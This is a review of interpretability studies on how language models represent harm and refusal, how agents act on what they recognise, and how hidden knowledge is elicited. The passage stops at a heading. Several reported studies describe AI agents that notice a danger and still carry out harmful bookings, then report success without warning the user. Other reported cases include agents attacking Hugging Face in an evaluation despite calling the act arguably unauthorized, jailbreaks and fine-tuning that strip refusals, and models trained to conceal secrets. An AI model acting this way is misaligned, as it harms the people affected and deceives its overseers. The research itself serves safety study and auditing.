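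The overlap also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and least similar between layers 20 and 28. Low similarity at some layers cannot establish that the directions have different effects, so testing what each one does is more informative.

### The reply inversion task

In an ordinary conversation, representing a request as harmful and preparing to refuse it both lead to a refusal. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two lead to different replies. After the user's request, they ask the model whether the request could cause harm, and tell it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

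Suppose a user asks how to kill the lights in a room. A model that represents the request as harmless should answer "No", a word typical of refusals. Steering that makes the model represent the request as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", a word typical of compliance, while steering that only makes refusal wording more likely should leave the answer as "No".

| Steering applied to a harmless request | Reply in ordinary use | Answer to the question about harm |
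|---|---|---|
| None | The model helps | "No" |
| Toward harm | Refusals increase | Shifts toward "Certainly" |
| Toward refusal | Refusals increase | Mostly stays "No" |

The researchers found the same separation with harmful requests, where the answer without steering should be "Certainly". Steering away from harm changed the answer to "No", while steering away from refusal did not. The main results are for Qwen2, and the Llama 3 results are consistent with them.

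Together, the two columns of replies are the best evidence in the study that the direction represents harm, which would explain both why the models refused harmless requests and why "No" changed to "Certainly". Merely promoting agreement would not have caused the refusals, and merely promoting refusal wording would not have produced "Certainly".

The main comparison in the table varies both the direction and the tokens it is applied to, so it does not isolate the effect of the direction. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm. They applied the refusal direction to every token, including the markers just before the reply, because it had almost no effect when restricted to the earlier tokens. When both directions were restricted to those earlier tokens, only the harmfulness direction changed the answers, which supports the separation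 between the two. However, the refusal direction came from the end of the template and may not work at other positions.

A single changed answer would also be ambiguous. Steering a harmless request *away* from refusal tended to produce "Certainly" as well, presumably because it made affirmative wording more likely. The whole pattern of changes is needed to distinguish a judgment about harm from a preference for certain words. The answer "No" is not a refusal, since the model is answering the question it was asked. The refusal direction may promote words associated with refusing more than a decision to withhold help. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe it as encoding surface-level refusal signals.

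The harmfulness direction is also an average over categories of harm that models partly distinguish. The researchers computed a separate direction for each category and tested them in Qwen2 on requests from one category, which covered hate, harassment and violence. Steering away from that category's own direction changed the answer to "No" in 100% of cases, as did steering away from the direction for adult content. The rate was only 32% for the political campaigning direction and 52% for the average over all categories. The refusal directions for the same categories were much more similar to one another. A harm reading that works for violence may therefore not work for other kinds of harm.

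### How often the harm reading is right

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm reading into a detector called Latent Guard. It computes the two averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and flags a request if its harm reading is above zero. This adds little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. Its accuracy on the two kinds of exception varied widely between models.

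| Model | Answered harmful requests read as harmful | Refused harmless requests read as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 | 54.6% | 91.6% |

For Qwen2, the reading was above zero for 54.6% of the harmful requests but only 8.4% of the harmless requests that the model refused, so a positive reading is informative. However, the measure missed nearly half of the harmful requests, and in those cases it doesn't support the claim that the model recognized the harm and complied anyway.

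The misses may have occurred because the model failed to represent the harm, or because it represented a kind of harm that the averages did not cover. Zero may also be the wrong cutoff, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the requests may be borderline. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, flagged only 45.5%, 37.3% and 59.4% of the answered harmful requests in the three test sets.

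The harm reading has also helped to distinguish how jailbreaks succeed. In some successful jailbreaks, the refusal reading fell while the harm reading stayed high. In others, the harm reading also fell, so the model represented a harmful request as harmless. Across three kinds of jailbreak and the three models, Latent Guard still flagged between 41.6% and 100% of prompts.

Chua and colleagues found that jailbreaks had similarly varied effects in Llama 3.1 8B. One lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal high, another lowered both, and a third lowered the harm signal while the refusal signal remained active. The model still complied in the third case, which is evidence against treating the refusal signal as the model's decision.

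The harm reading was much less accurate on kinds of data that had not been used to compute the averages. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it detected 31.7% of unsafe inputs with Llama 3 and 34.0% with Qwen2. With Llama 2 it detected 72.7%, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of the safe inputs. On a set of texts for testing content moderation, Qwen2's reading detected 21.5% of the sexual content. Adding about 50 examples of sexual content to the harmful average raised this to 94.1%. This suggests that the activations already contained much of the relevant information and that the original averages were too narrow to detect it.

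Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give a less charitable explanation for such failures in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the hidden state of each prompt's last token, mostly at the last layer, in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on new examples from the collections used for training, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 30.5% on an unfamiliar collection of harmful requests.

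They then replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still called most of the altered requests malicious. When the researchers reworded the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The classifiers also called between 40% and 80% of XSTest's safe questions malicious. The classifiers had evidently learned to detect typical phrasing and alarming words.

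This does not refute the findings about the harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues used a different position, averaged over layers, and showed that the direction changes answers about harm. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the same is true of their classifiers. But Latent Guard's success on XSTest may be partly because its harmless average included other XSTest questions. Researchers who want to predict behavior from a harm reading should first test it on requests that differ in phrasing, source and category from those used to define it.

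### Fine-tuning changed the replies more than the readings

A model's harm readings can stay nearly the same when training removes its disposition to refuse, which suggests that they don't capture that disposition. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then began to accept other harmful requests, but their harm readings for those requests hardly changed, regardless of the number of examples.

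This helps Latent Guard, which would still flag the requests, but it makes dispositions harder to infer, because the same reading accompanied refusal before the training and compliance after it.

An appendix to the study reports that the refusal representation also largely survived fine-tuning. The researchers took activations at the end of the template and subtracted those for accepted harmless requests from those for harmful requests that the models accepted after fine-tuning. Adding this difference to the activations for other harmless requests still produced high refusal rates. The effect weakened only slightly as the number of training examples grew.

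So the requests that the models now answered still differed from harmless ones along a direction that can cause refusal. As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose the probability of refusing is sigmoid(4r − c), where r is the strength of the refusal signal and c sets how strong it has to be.

Before fine-tuning (r = 1, c = 2): sigmoid(2) = 0.88

After fine-tuning (r = 1, c = 6): sigmoid(−2) = 0.12

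After fine-tuning, with steering that raises r to 2: sigmoid(2) = 0.88

Fine-tuning here leaves the signal unchanged but raises the amount that the later computation requires. A researcher who measured only r would see no change, and one who steered strongly enough could still cause refusals. The experiment does not establish that fine-tuning works this way, and the real change may be more complicated. But it does show that neither reading can be treated as the disposition, which also depends on how the rest of the network responds to the signals. That response can change while the signals stay much the same.

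A model that is likely to begin its reply with a refusal can still go on to produce harmful content. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter coding model after harmful fine-tuning. The model had an initial refusal probability between 0.6 and 0.9 on 68 harmful requests, and it still produced harmful content later in its replies to 52 of them (76.5%). A measurement taken just before the reply begins may therefore predict the opening sentence but not the rest of the reply.

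Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also report in *Knowing without Acting* that models can represent harm without refusing, although they found this in models whose internal workings they had altered.

### Training harm recognition and refusal to act together

The link between recognizing harm and refusing can be strengthened as well as weakened. Chua and colleagues started from the observation that a harm signal often appears during a reply even when it was missing at the end of the request. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful replies. For two of the three jailbreaks studied, the harm and refusal signals were both strong in these activations, but the models continued the harmful replies.

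Their description of this as the model knowing what it is producing goes beyond the evidence. They defined the direction for harm in replies by subtracting the average for harmless replies from the average for harmful ones, so a high score means that harmful text can be decoded as harmful while the model writes it. This is expected of a model that processes its own output as it processes any other text. The score alone does not show whether the signal could influence what the model writes next.

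Their method, HARC, trains the model to have both signals whenever a request is harmful. For a harmful request, the central part of the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = max(0, m − harm) + max(0, m − refusal)

Here "harm" is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and "refusal" is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. The target for both is m, and a similarity already above m adds nothing to the loss. For harmless requests, the loss penalizes either similarity if it is above zero. HARC applies the same scheme to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful requests explicitly and keep its behavior on harmless requests close to the original.

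HARC lowered the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5 7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without the terms for the two signals, lowered it to 0.157 and 0.257, so explicit training on refusals could account for much of the gain in safety. The extra terms had a clearer benefit on XSTest's harmless questions. HARC reduced refusals of these questions in both models, with Llama's rate falling from 0.109 to 0.035, while ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's rate to 0.239.

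HARC shows that the relation between the harm and refusal signals is a product of training and can be changed. The harm and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers and in the layers after them. Chua and colleagues found the original separation in five model families, and HARC also lowered attack success in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

It is less clear that the trained models refuse *because* they recognize harm. The loss raises the harm and refusal signals separately on the same requests, without making one depend on the other. A model could reduce this loss by strengthening the refusal signal in response to some other cue, such as the phrasing of the training requests. One test for dependence would be to lower the harm signal in both the trained and original models and check whether refusals fall more in the trained model.

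With HARC, one kind of jailbreak still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama, down from 35%. Its prompts produced almost no harm signal, and the researchers infer that HARC had nothing to strengthen. This fits the idea that HARC works through recognition, but ordinary fine-tuning did no better on the same jailbreak. Further training on about 160 harmful examples undid HARC's effect, so a model's current link between recognition and refusal is weak evidence of how it will behave after more training.

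### Neither representation is shown to be a value

Together, these experiments justify the claim that representations of harm and refusal can vary separately, and that each can influence what a model says. When steering toward harm changes both a model's refusals and its answers about harm in the ways the content "harmful" predicts, the representation is not only decodable but also meets the condition for being causally used in those tasks. The evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the reply inversion results come from models about a tenth of that size.

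If preventing harm is one of a model's values, the model should try another way to prevent it when it can't refuse, such as by giving a warning or suggesting something safer. Removing the refusal direction comes close to testing this, because it blocks refusal, the usual way of preventing harm. But the models that Arditi and colleagues altered in this way often gave unsafe replies. For example, Llama 3 8B wrote a defamatory article that it had previously declined to write.

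That result is only weak evidence against these models having a robust aim of preventing harm. The removed direction may also have carried some information about harm, in which case the intervention impaired recognition as well as refusal. Removing it at every layer might also have disabled other ways of responding to harm. A better test would leave recognition of harm intact, block only the usual refusal, and count warnings, omissions and safer alternatives separately. These studies mostly recorded refusal phrases, one-word answers or whether a reply was harmful, so they could easily have missed these other responses.

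The refusal direction is even less likely to be a value. It can make a model decline to discuss yoga, which prevents no harm, and in the inversion task it favored "No" whether or not that answer was true. The harmfulness direction has more suitable content, but one would expect a belief about the request to have that kind of content too. Neither direction corresponds to the number *d* in the earlier formula, which determined whether the model used its recognition of harm to prevent harm or cause it. Finding a state that does would require situations with more than two possible replies. This is one reason to study models that use tools and can recognize a danger but carry out the task anyway.

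## Tests of whether what a model represents reaches its actions

When a chat model recognizes a harmful request, the obvious response is to refuse. An agent that uses tools takes many steps, and it may encounter the fact that should stop it long before the step that does the damage. Several recent studies compare what such agents represent, or can report when asked, with what they then do. They find large gaps, which have more than one cause.

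### Four explanations for the same failure

Suppose the probability that an agent stops before a dangerous step is

sigmoid(w × a − 2 − k)

Here a is 1 if the agent represents the danger and 0 if it does not, w is how strongly that representation affects the action, and k is the strength of anything that favors going ahead, such as finishing the task. When a = 1, w = 4 and k = 0, the agent stops with probability 0.88. Any one of four faults would reduce this to 0.12.

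| Explanation | Score inside the sigmoid | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The information is absent when the agent acts | a = 0, so 0 − 2 − 0 = −2 | Show the agent the information again just before it acts. It should now stop. |
| The information is present but unused | w = 0, so 0 − 2 − 0 = −2 | Swap whole activations between matching dangerous and safe cases. The action should not change. |
| Another consideration outweighs it | k = 4, so 4 − 2 − 4 = −2 | Remove the competing consideration. The agent should now stop. |
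| The probe misreads the model | The probe reads 1, but the model uses another number, b, which is 0, so 4b − 2 = −2 | Alter only what the probe reads, then swap whole activations. Only the swap should change the action, at least in some pairs of cases. |

"It knew and did it anyway" describes only the third case well. Even in that case, the representation has some effect, as it did in the jailbroken Model A.

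Activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs, can also mislead. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model with 599,296 parameters that adds three-digit numbers. Linear probes recovered the digits of the answer perfectly. Patching then suggested which parts of the model produced the answer, but some of those parts failed the test on new problems. An agent's actions have more possible causes than a sum does, so any such test needs to be confirmed on new cases.

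### Agents that identify a harm when asked and still cause it

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks for computer-use agents, which operate a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. In one task, an email asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another says the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself, so the agent has to combine them. Every task also has a harmless version. For this task, the hot tub might be at 32 °C instead. The website's server log records which pages the agent opened and what it booked.

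Ten configurations of open-weight and commercial models, from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, completed at least 91.8% of the harmless twins. They also made 70.9% to 91.6% of the harmful bookings without written reasoning, and 17.5% to 51.9% with it. When one sentence in the user's instruction stated the hazard, the rates for all ten fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of their five configurations completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless twins.

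The agents had nearly always opened the page containing the decisive fact. To test whether they could recognize the problem, Zhou and colleagues showed the same models all the relevant pages at once and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. As agents, they had carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks, but when shown the pages they answered "stop" for 81% to 89% of those. Without reasoning, they judged much less accurately, answering "stop" for 62% to 73% of harmful tasks and 38% to 44% of harmless ones.

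Many agents also described the problem in their reasoning during the task. Based on other language models' classifications of this text, one DeepSeek model stated the conflict in 81% to 87% of the runs in which it went on to cause harm. In one run, the agent wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the scan. These agents usually reported success without telling the user about the danger.

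This may result from how the agents' software handles memory, rather than from one consideration outweighing another. At each step, the agent receives the current screenshot, the two before it, and a text record of its earlier replies and actions, but not its earlier reasoning. Filling in a booking form takes several steps, so an email read at the start is usually no longer in the input when the agent confirms. An agent could therefore notice a conflict and note it in its reasoning, but have neither the email nor the note when it makes the booking.

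Zhou and colleagues tested what agents could still recognize at the review page, where the next click confirms the booking. They replayed runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash up to that page and made two copies of each, one in which the agent continued as usual and one in which it first had to say whether the action should go ahead. Asking the agent first reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it.

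The effect depended on where the agent had read about the person at risk. When the fact was in the website's own record, which was still in view, agents answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks, and harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 percentage points. When they had read it several screens earlier in the email, they answered "stop" in only 2% to 14%, even though the same model could identify most of the harms with every page in front of it. For facts in the email, the main problem seems to be that the information was absent when the agent acted.

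Absence does not explain all the failures, because the agents approved more than half of the harmful actions when asked, even with the record in view. The replays also used a different DeepSeek model from the one that stated the conflict in more than 80% of its harmful runs, so some of that model's failures could still be cases of outweighing. Showing the agent its earlier reasoning again at the review page would help to settle this, since stopping at that point would indicate that the original error was a failure of memory.

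Two further comparisons make indifference to harm a less likely explanation. First, Zhou and colleagues put the same warning in different places. In four DeepSeek configurations, agents caused harm in 7.4% to 58.3% of runs when the warning was in the email, but in 0.2% to 26.1% when the user's instruction quoted the same person's warning word for word. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the channel the warning came through. Memory could also contribute, because text from the user stays in the agent's input and screenshots do not.

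Second, they replaced safety limits with budget limits, such as a rule against booking any tour above £250. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the budget in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with it, compared with 82.3% and 52.6% for the matching safety limits. If the agents had broken safety limits only because they gave safety little weight, they should have respected the budgets more often. The comparison isn't perfect, because agents often exceeded a budget even when the user had stated it, perhaps treating it as negotiable.

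Outweighing is a more plausible explanation for an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, OpenAI's report quotes an agent that called such an action arguably unauthorized but continued because it could help achieve the goal. The same source also says that an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood found that such concerns rarely made agents stop. This evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning and behavior, not their activations, so it does not establish which internal states caused the attack.

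### Accurate estimates and poor moves in games

Games make it easier to measure a gap between information and action, because one can calculate the best move for any belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) repeatedly played simple games against an opponent that chose between moves A and B with fixed probabilities. The prompt listed the payoffs and all previous moves. Linear probes estimated the opponent's probabilities from the model's activations just before its next move.

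The best move is the one with the highest expected payoff:

expected payoff of a move = p × (payoff if the opponent plays A) + (1 − p) × (payoff if the opponent plays B)

where p is the estimated probability that the opponent plays A. Suppose that playing A earns 8 points against A and 2 against B, while playing B earns 4 and 6. If p is 0.7, A has an expected payoff of 6.2 and B has one of 4.6, so A is better. This remains true for any p above 0.5, so even a rough estimate is often enough to choose correctly.

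Choosing the best move according to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have captured 96.2% of the possible improvement. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play.

The 95% figure includes small losses as well as large ones. The comparison uses the probability a model gives each move, so a model that gives the better move a probability of 0.9 still earns slightly less than a player who always chooses it. But Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used each model's most likely move instead.

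Steering the models along the probe's direction tests whether the estimates influence the moves. In these simple games, steering moved a model's choices toward those it makes against the intended kind of opponent in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a version of poker, steering gpt-oss toward representing an opponent's card as stronger had the intended effect only about as often as expected by chance.

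#### Whether the probe missed what governs the moves

A weak steering effect could mean that the model holds an accurate estimate but makes poor use of it. It could also mean that the probe found only one part of a richer representation, spread across many directions, that governs the move. In that case, steering has little effect because it changes only that part, and the result doesn't show how well the model acts on its beliefs. The birth-year probes of Emneby and colleagues show that this can happen, since the most accurate one was useless for changing the model's answers.

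Sobotka and colleagues reply that the two readings are largely the same, because they define an internal belief as an estimate that a linear probe can recover at the point where the model chooses its move. Each later component begins by applying a linear map to the activations, so it could read the estimate as easily as the probe does. The model then only has to compare the expected payoffs of two moves, using numbers in the prompt. If the representation that governs the move doesn't include the estimate, the model has failed to turn available information into a good move. In their view, the objection describes one way this failure might happen, not an alternative to it.

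They add that the payoff comparison involves no steering. The information in a model's activations would support a better move than the one it chooses, whatever it uses to choose. The estimates that the models state when asked would also support a better move, and they involve no probe.

This reply supports the claim that the model didn't use useful information, but not the stronger claim that it believed one thing and acted against it. Sobotka and colleagues accept that their definition does not assume the model uses the estimate. Predicting the model's next move requires finding the representation that governs it, and the objection is that the probe may not have found that representation.

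The opponent's probabilities are also the easiest quantity for a probe to compute on its own. A linear predictor given only the payoffs and past moves, without the model's activations, estimated them almost as well. The activations may therefore only record past moves, which the probe then counts. The probes also did well on quantities that require more than counting, such as the strategies from which neither player would gain by deviating, while the same predictor did no better than chance. Those results are better evidence that the models had computed something, but the payoff comparison doesn't use them.

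This doubt does not apply to the estimates that the models state, but those estimates have the same problem seen in the computer-use agents. Asking a model for an estimate may cause it to compute one that it would not have computed when choosing a move.

Probes trained at successive layers could often still decode information about the opponent in the late layers, where the model's choice also becomes easiest to predict. This is evidence against the information disappearing before the model acts. In Llama, probes that classified the opponent as one of two types improved suddenly around layer 30, and probes that predicted the model's own move improved between layers 35 and 40. This order suggests that the model computes the opponent's type before its own move, but it does not show that the move depends on the type.

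A model can also choose good moves when the probed information is hard to find. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the opponent's type from two possible sets of payoffs. Probes identified the type least accurately in this version, yet Llama chose the best move 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may act directly on the history and payoffs, without representing the type. If so, even an accurate probe for the type would be a poor way to predict the model's moves.

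Part of the poor play had a simpler cause, a preference for the letter A. When the best move was labeled "A", Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was labeled "B", the probability was much lower and more variable. Listing B first did not remove the preference. This fits the third explanation in the table, except that a habit, rather than a goal, outweighs the estimate. Stating the estimate in the prompt partly corrected the habit but did not consistently raise payoffs.

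The gap may be smaller in newer models. If OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had played the best response to its own stated estimates, its payoff would have improved in only 8.5% of games with two moves, but in 28.1% of games with three.

### A robot that detects danger without avoiding it

*Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies OmniVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that plans a robot's path from camera images and a goal. It was trained to reproduce the paths of human operators. To test whether it treated people differently from objects, the researchers replaced pedestrians in photographs with objects such as traffic cones. This made no systematic difference to the paths the model planned. How far it steered around a person or object depended mainly on how much that person or object stood out from the background.

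Probes nevertheless distinguished people from objects, most easily around layer 9. Other probes detected an approaching collision with about 74% accuracy at every depth, including the output layer. It is hard to say how good these probes were without knowing the accuracy of always guessing the same answer, which could be high if most moments are safe. In the frames that led to danger, the model's planned paths came within 0.305 meters of an obstacle on average, less than the robot's width of 0.6 meters.

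Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had a danger signal but did not use it. They then trained the model further in two stages. In the first, they gave the part that produces the path direct access to layer 9, where people and objects are easiest to distinguish, and trained it to leave more room for people. The second stage addressed danger and needed no new connection, because danger was already decodable at the output layer. They labeled each moment using recordings of what happened next, and trained the model to slow down, steer away or stop when a collision was near.

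| Training | Near-collisions in 4,902 frames | Score for giving people more room than objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,460 | 52.8% |
| First stage only | 2,580 | 96.0% |
| Second stage only | 1,043 | 36.0% |
| Both | 334 | 93.0% |

Connecting the signal for people changed how the model treated people but did not make it safer. Even after both stages of training, the model gave people only 4.5 centimeters of extra room on average. Most of the safety gain came with the second stage and did not depend on the connection to layer 9. Without that connection, both stages together still reduced near-collisions to 326, although the score for treating people differently fell to 41%.

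These results fit the idea that the original model had information about danger but had not learned to act on it, especially as the human operators almost never stopped in the recordings. But the training might have taught the model a new way to detect danger instead of connecting its actions to the existing signal. A version trained without danger labels also had 45.7% fewer near-collisions than the original, so learning to respond to danger can explain only part of the gain. Removing the original danger direction from the trained model and checking whether its paths become less safe would test whether it relies on that signal.

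### Concepts that a model represents because of an instruction

In all these studies the system represents something that ought to affect its action, but a model can also represent a concept that should have no effect. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked models from Anthropic's Claude family to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in other trials told them not to think about it. He then measured the cosine similarity between the activations during copying and a direction for the word, and compared it with the similarity for other unrelated words.

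All the models represented the word above this baseline when told to think about it. Most also did so when told *not* to, though less strongly. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction. When sentences only mentioned the word, for example to say that no such thing exists, the positive and negative versions differed much less or not at all. The instruction therefore had an effect on the activations beyond that of the word appearing in the prompt.

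The models also differed at the final layer, which directly determines the next token. The word's representation was still above baseline there in the older Claude 3 models, but it had faded to baseline in Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study. Lindsey compares the older pattern to an impulse to say the word and calls the newer one "silent". A middle-layer probe for "aquariums" could thus correctly detect what Claude Opus 4.1 represents without predicting what it will write. The probe could also be active because somebody told the model to avoid the subject, and a probe for deception or harm might have the same problem.

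The fading is evidence that the representation was not directly pushing the model to say "aquariums" at that position, but it does not prove that the representation has no effect. Attention at later tokens can read the middle layers of earlier ones, so a concept that fades before the final layer could still influence what the model writes a few words later. The model might also encode the word along some other direction in the last layers. To test whether the middle-layer representation has a later effect, one could remove the concept from those layers while the model copies the sentence, then ask the model what it had been thinking about and see whether its answer changes.

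## Experiments on knowledge that models hold but do not state

An agent can fail to act on a danger it can identify, and a model can also act on a fact it denies knowing. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model holds and may use but does not state. Latent knowledge is easier to study than a disposition because an experimenter can plant a fact in a model and then check whether a method recovers it.

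### The original problem and an early method

Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could put a screen in front of the camera so that the video still shows the diamond, and someone watching would believe it was safe. The AI's activations might contain the fact that the diamond is gone, because the AI had to work out what the thief would do in order to predict the video.

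One could train a second network, a "reporter", to answer questions using the AI's activations, with training cases where people know the answer. But a reporter that translates what the AI represents would do as well in this training as one that predicts what a person watching the video would say. The two give the same answers in every case that people label correctly and different answers when people are fooled, so adding more labels of the same kind does not help distinguish them.

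Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed in 2022, tried to do without labels. It writes out a yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training minimizes

loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The squared difference measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly consistent, so the other term penalizes low confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

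A probe can minimize this loss without tracking truth or what the model believes. For example, if the activations also encode what a flat-earther would say, that feature is 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No" on the question "Is the Earth round?", so its loss is zero. The loss is also zero for any other feature that is 1 for one answer and 0 for the other, including one that marks false answers as 1 and true answers as 0. Someone who already knows the answers can check which feature the probe has found, but the method was meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

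The two earlier proposals lacked a known correct answer to check results against. More recent experiments provide one by training a model to hold a secret that the researchers chose. Audits for planted behaviors take the same approach.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a game based on Taboo. Each version gave hints about its own secret word without saying it or confirming a correct guess. The word did not appear in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

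The researchers looked for the word with the logit lens. At its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step early, to the activation h at some middle layer:

token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation and softmax turns scores into probabilities. In the version whose secret word was "smile", the probability of that word peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. The researchers also ran an SAE on layer 32 and mapped its most active features to words. For comparison, they used black-box methods, which need only the model's inputs and outputs. In one of these, prefilling, they wrote the start of the model's reply ("My secret word is") and let the model finish it.

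| Method | Secret found at least once in ten attempts | Correct over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Prefilling, before any play | 15.0% | 2.0% |
| Prefilling, after three turns of play | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95.0% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35.0% | 16.5% |
| SAE, one guess | 35.0% | 12.0% |
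| Logit lens, five guesses | 75.0% | 35.0% |
| SAE, five guesses | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Reading the activations worked far better than asking the model. But when each attempt allowed only one guess, it did much worse than prefilling a model that had already played a few turns or giving the hints to another model. The other model succeeded partly because of a weakness in the game, since a good hint is supposed to give the word away.

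Later the same year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added two secrets that are harder to guess. They trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to follow an extra instruction without revealing what it said. The instruction, which might be to reply in Polish or to use exactly three sentences, was written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. They also trained two versions of Gemma 2 9B on questions about health, lifestyle and similar subjects, one with answers that always suited a woman and the other with answers that always suited a man. If a user asked, "Just between us, what's my gender?", the model replied that it had no information about this.

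The researchers first had to show that the models had learned their secrets. They asked the Taboo model to give hints about any word, to see whether it would pick its secret word. They gave the second model encoded instructions that it had not seen in training. They asked the third model to choose between two answers to questions where the right answer depended on the user's gender, which the questions did not reveal. All three did much better than the original models and about as well as an original model with the secret written in its prompt. The result for the encoded instructions is weaker evidence of new knowledge, because Llama could already decode some Base64.

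They then measured how much each method helped a small language model, the auditor, guess the secret. On ordinary prompts, where the trained model was using its secret to answer, words from the logit lens and the SAE generally raised the auditor's success rate. Words extracted from the original model with the same methods did not help, apart from a slight benefit with the encoded instructions, so the signal came mostly from the training, not the wording of the prompts. The signal could still be misleading, since another method, which looks for the tokens whose vectors are most similar to an activation, sometimes returned words for both genders.

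When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling worked best, letting the auditor find the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and SAEs also improved on the reply alone for both secrets, but by less. Nearly every method, including prefilling, failed on the Taboo model, apparently because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language made prefilling work noticeably better.

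An earlier draft of the study reported much better results for the logit lens and SAEs on the Taboo model. For that draft, the researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models only on conversations related to the secret, which constantly biased the models' activations toward it. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, and the advantage disappeared. A method that finds a planted secret may therefore be detecting a side effect of the training used to plant it.

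### Use implies representation, but not the reverse

The case for looking inside these models assumes, as Cywiński and colleagues state, that a model has to represent its secret in order to act on it. For the encoded instruction, this follows almost directly from how token scores are computed. The model computes them from the final activation alone, so if changing the instruction changes the scores, it must also have changed that activation. The user's gender is stored in the model's weights and not in the prompt, so the comparison is between the version trained for women and the version trained for men. If they score the possible replies to the same question differently, their final activations must differ too, provided that training did not change how scores are computed from them.

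Behavior can therefore support a conclusion about representation, but only where the fact makes a difference to the output. A model can refuse to discuss the user's gender without working out what the gender is, since the refusal would be the same either way. Cywiński and colleagues give this as the reason the logit lens and SAEs did worse on direct questions, where only a fraction of the activations they examined contained the secret. Researchers who find no trace of a secret in the activations may have asked a question that the model could answer without it.

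The argument also doesn't establish what form the representation takes. A model could have a single state that means "the user is a woman", or it could have learned separate habits about clothes, medical screening and fitness advice that together produce the same behavior. Either would make the activations of the two versions differ. Testing the models on subjects absent from their training would help distinguish these possibilities, because a habit about clothes should not affect an answer about something else.

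The reverse inference fails because a model may not use a concept it represents, as Model B showed. Finding "female" in a model's activations would not by itself show that its advice depended on the user's gender. In these experiments, the advice itself is the evidence of use. When researchers study harm and refusal, they usually start with a reading from the activations and want to know what the model will do. The premise about secrets does not support that inference.

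### A model that always answers YES

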